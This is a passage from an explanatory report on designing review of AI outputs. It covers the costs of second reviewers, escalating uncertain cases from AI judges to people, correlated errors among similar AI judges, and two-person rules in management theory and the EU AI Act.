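| Second reviewer who catches 30% of missed faults | 39.5 | 10.5 | 214 |

The first reviewer found one fault for every 29 readings. If a reading costs $5, the independent second reviewer costs about $460 for each extra fault found, and the one with similar blind spots about $1,070. One reviewer is enough if a missed fault would cost less than a second reviewer would spend to find it. A typing error in an internal memo would probably cost less, but a fault in infusion pump software would cost more.

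These figures assume that the first reviewer works just as hard when someone else will also read the output. If each reviewer relies on the other and catches only 45% of faults instead of 70%, the two together catch about 34.9 faults, slightly fewer than one careful reviewer would catch at about half the cost.

Experiments with AI advice offer some indirect evidence for this risk. In the fact-checking experiments in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026), people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was completely unsure. They were relying on an AI, though, and might rely less on a colleague. The proof by Yin and colleagues suggests that paying two reviewers for agreeing with each other would make the problem worse, because when the AI is rarely wrong, two people who both accept its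 answers without reading them will almost always agree.

An organiser can reduce this risk by hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second and by measuring each reviewer's work separately with planted errors. Each reviewer should also know that the other's approval will not excuse a missed fault.

### Passing on cases when the AI is unsure

A second reading is more efficient if it covers only the doubtful cases. Suppose nine of the 15 missed faults are in the 200 approved outputs that the first reviewer was least sure about. A second reviewer who catches 70% of those nine finds an average of 6.3 faults in 200 readings, or about one for every 32. But the other six faults get no second reading, so the method depends on how well the first reviewer's confidence reflects the risk of error.

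Agarwal and colleagues used this approach for fact-checking. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often such statements were true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct verdict.

When GPT-4o's probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people did worse than they would have by following it. In between, they did better. When GPT-4o put the chance at 50%, for example, people were right 62% of the time. The researchers used these limits to decide which cases to pass to a person, and tested several arrangements with 2,000 new participants:

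| Who gives the verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A person without the AI | 68.9% |
| A person who sees the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise a person without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise a person who sees its probability | 74.9% |

Passing only the uncertain cases to a person was more accurate than having a person decide every case. Showing people the AI's probability in those uncertain cases made almost no difference. The participants erred mainly by overestimating how reliable their own information was, rather than by distrusting the AI.

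The best arrangement beat the AI alone by only 1.6 points, and the gain may be smaller with newer models. Agarwal and colleagues used the earlier participants' results to predict accuracy with GPT-5.6 Sol. With web search, that model was right on 86.4% of statements. The best policy would pass 13.9% of statements to people and raise accuracy to 86.7%. If people decided every case after seeing the model's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These predictions are for untrained online workers, and expert fact-checkers might add more.

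*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies escalation to AI judges that predict which of two answers people will prefer. A cheap model judges first and passes the pair to a stronger model if its confidence is too low. If the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict, and an organiser could send the pair to people.

To measure confidence, the researchers have the model judge each pair several times, each time with a different set of example judgments. Confidence is low if these simulated raters disagree. The researchers set the threshold for accepting a verdict using a few hundred pairs that people have already judged. They start with a very strict one and lower it step by step as long as they can be statistically confident that the model's disagreement with people stays below a chosen limit.

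On real chatbot conversations, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when judging every pair. With a target of 85% agreement, the three-judge system gave a verdict on 63% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 runs. GPT-4, the most expensive judge, gave only 17.5% of these verdicts. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts whenever their predicted probability was above 85% met the target in only 0.1% of runs. These are old models, but the comparison shows why an organiser should test a judge's stated confidence against human verdicts before relying on it.

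*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* points out that the method assumes lower confidence goes with a higher risk of disagreement, which may not be true in practice. The guarantee is also about average agreement, which is a poor target when faults are rare. If 5% of outputs are faulty, a judge that approves everything agrees with a perfect reviewer 95% of the time, so it would meet a 95% target without catching any faults or passing on any cases. For rare faults, the organiser should instead limit the share of faulty outputs that get through, and needs enough examples of them to set the threshold.

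The system's low confidence partly reflected the structure of the task, since people also agreed less on the pairs it declined. When several people judged the same pairs, an average of 90% sided with the majority on pairs the system had decided, compared with 82% on pairs it had declined. A stronger judge can help with a declined case if the first judge lacked skill or information, but a broader panel is better if people disagree because they want different things from an answer.

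### Passing on cases when reviewers disagree

An organiser can also have two reviewers read everything and pass a case to a third when they disagree. Suppose each reviewer independently catches 70% of the 50 faulty outputs and wrongly rejects 2% of the 950 sound ones. On average, they will disagree on 21 faulty outputs and about 37 sound ones, so the third reviewer reads only about 58. The third reviewer never sees the 4.5 faulty outputs that both approve. If the second reviewer catches only 30% of the faulty outputs the first missed, that number rises to 10.5.

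If two reviewers disagree about whether a patch crashes, a third can settle the dispute by running it. If they disagree about whether moral advice puts too much weight on loyalty, a third reviewer only breaks the tie, so the disagreement is a reason to record both views or ask a wider group.

Agreement between similar models is a poor reason to stop reviewing. Suppose 5% of outputs are faulty, and an AI judge approves 30% of the faulty outputs and 98% of the sound ones. After one approval, the chance that an output is faulty falls from 5% to 1.6%. Three independent approvals would lower it to 0.15%, but if the three judges always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 1.6%. An organiser who treated their approvals as independent would underestimate the risk about tenfold.

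Kohli's nine AI judges were worth about two independent votes, and their unanimous verdicts were wrong far more often than if all nine had been independent. Disagreement between such judges is still a useful reason to pass a case on. But before treating unanimity as a reason to stop, an organiser should have a careful person review a random sample of unanimous approvals, or check them with a different method such as running tests.

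### Two existing rules for adding people

The Vroom-Yetton-Jago model in management theory is a rule for choosing whether a manager should decide alone, consult subordinates or let the group decide. Victor Vroom and Philip Yetton published it in 1973, and Vroom revised it with Arthur Jago in 1988. The choice depends partly on whether the problem is structured. Other factors include whether the quality of the decision matters, whether the manager has enough information, and whether subordinates need to accept the decision.

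In this model, a problem is structured if the manager knows what information is missing and where to find it. Under the 1973 rules, if quality matters and the manager lacks information about an unstructured problem, the manager should bring the group together instead of deciding alone or consulting people one at a time. By analogy, a reviewer who needs one detail of a patch's specification can ask the person who wrote it. A reviewer of a long research report who does not know what might be missing has more reason to call a meeting.

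The analogy is imperfect because the model is about making decisions, not checking finished work. Structure in the model is also different from demonstrability. A manager may know exactly which facts to collect about a moral dilemma and still be unable to prove which choice is right.

The EU's AI Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera to a database. As adopted in 2024, Article 14(5) forbids users of such a system to act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

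The rule does not yet apply. The duties for this category of high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same date for sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 14.

Because both people must confirm a match, either can block it. If each would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches, two independent people would together confirm only 4%, but if the second always followed the first, they would confirm 20%. It is therefore important that they work separately. The rule also causes more true matches to be missed, since two independent people who each confirm 95% of true matches would together confirm only about 90%. Even if they work separately, both know that the system has proposed a match, so automation bias could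 affect them in the same way.

The Vroom-Yetton-Jago model depends mainly on structure and information, though its question about quality also involves the stakes. Article 14(5) depends on the stakes, because a false match can lead to action against the wrong person. It requires two people whether the photograph is sharp or blurred, although a match is much easier to demonstrate from a sharp one. Its exception for policing and border control follows neither principle, since mistakes in those areas can be especially harmful.

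Passing a case on when the first reviewer is unsure, or when two reviewers disagree, is a response to doubt, which can come from a lack of structure or from a difficult case. Escalation by disagreement saves no work compared with a fixed two-person rule, because two reviewers already read everything. Escalation by confidence needs far fewer readings, but it misses cases where the first reviewer is confident and wrong. Where such a mistake would be very serious, a fixed rule has the advantage of applying even when nobody has doubts.
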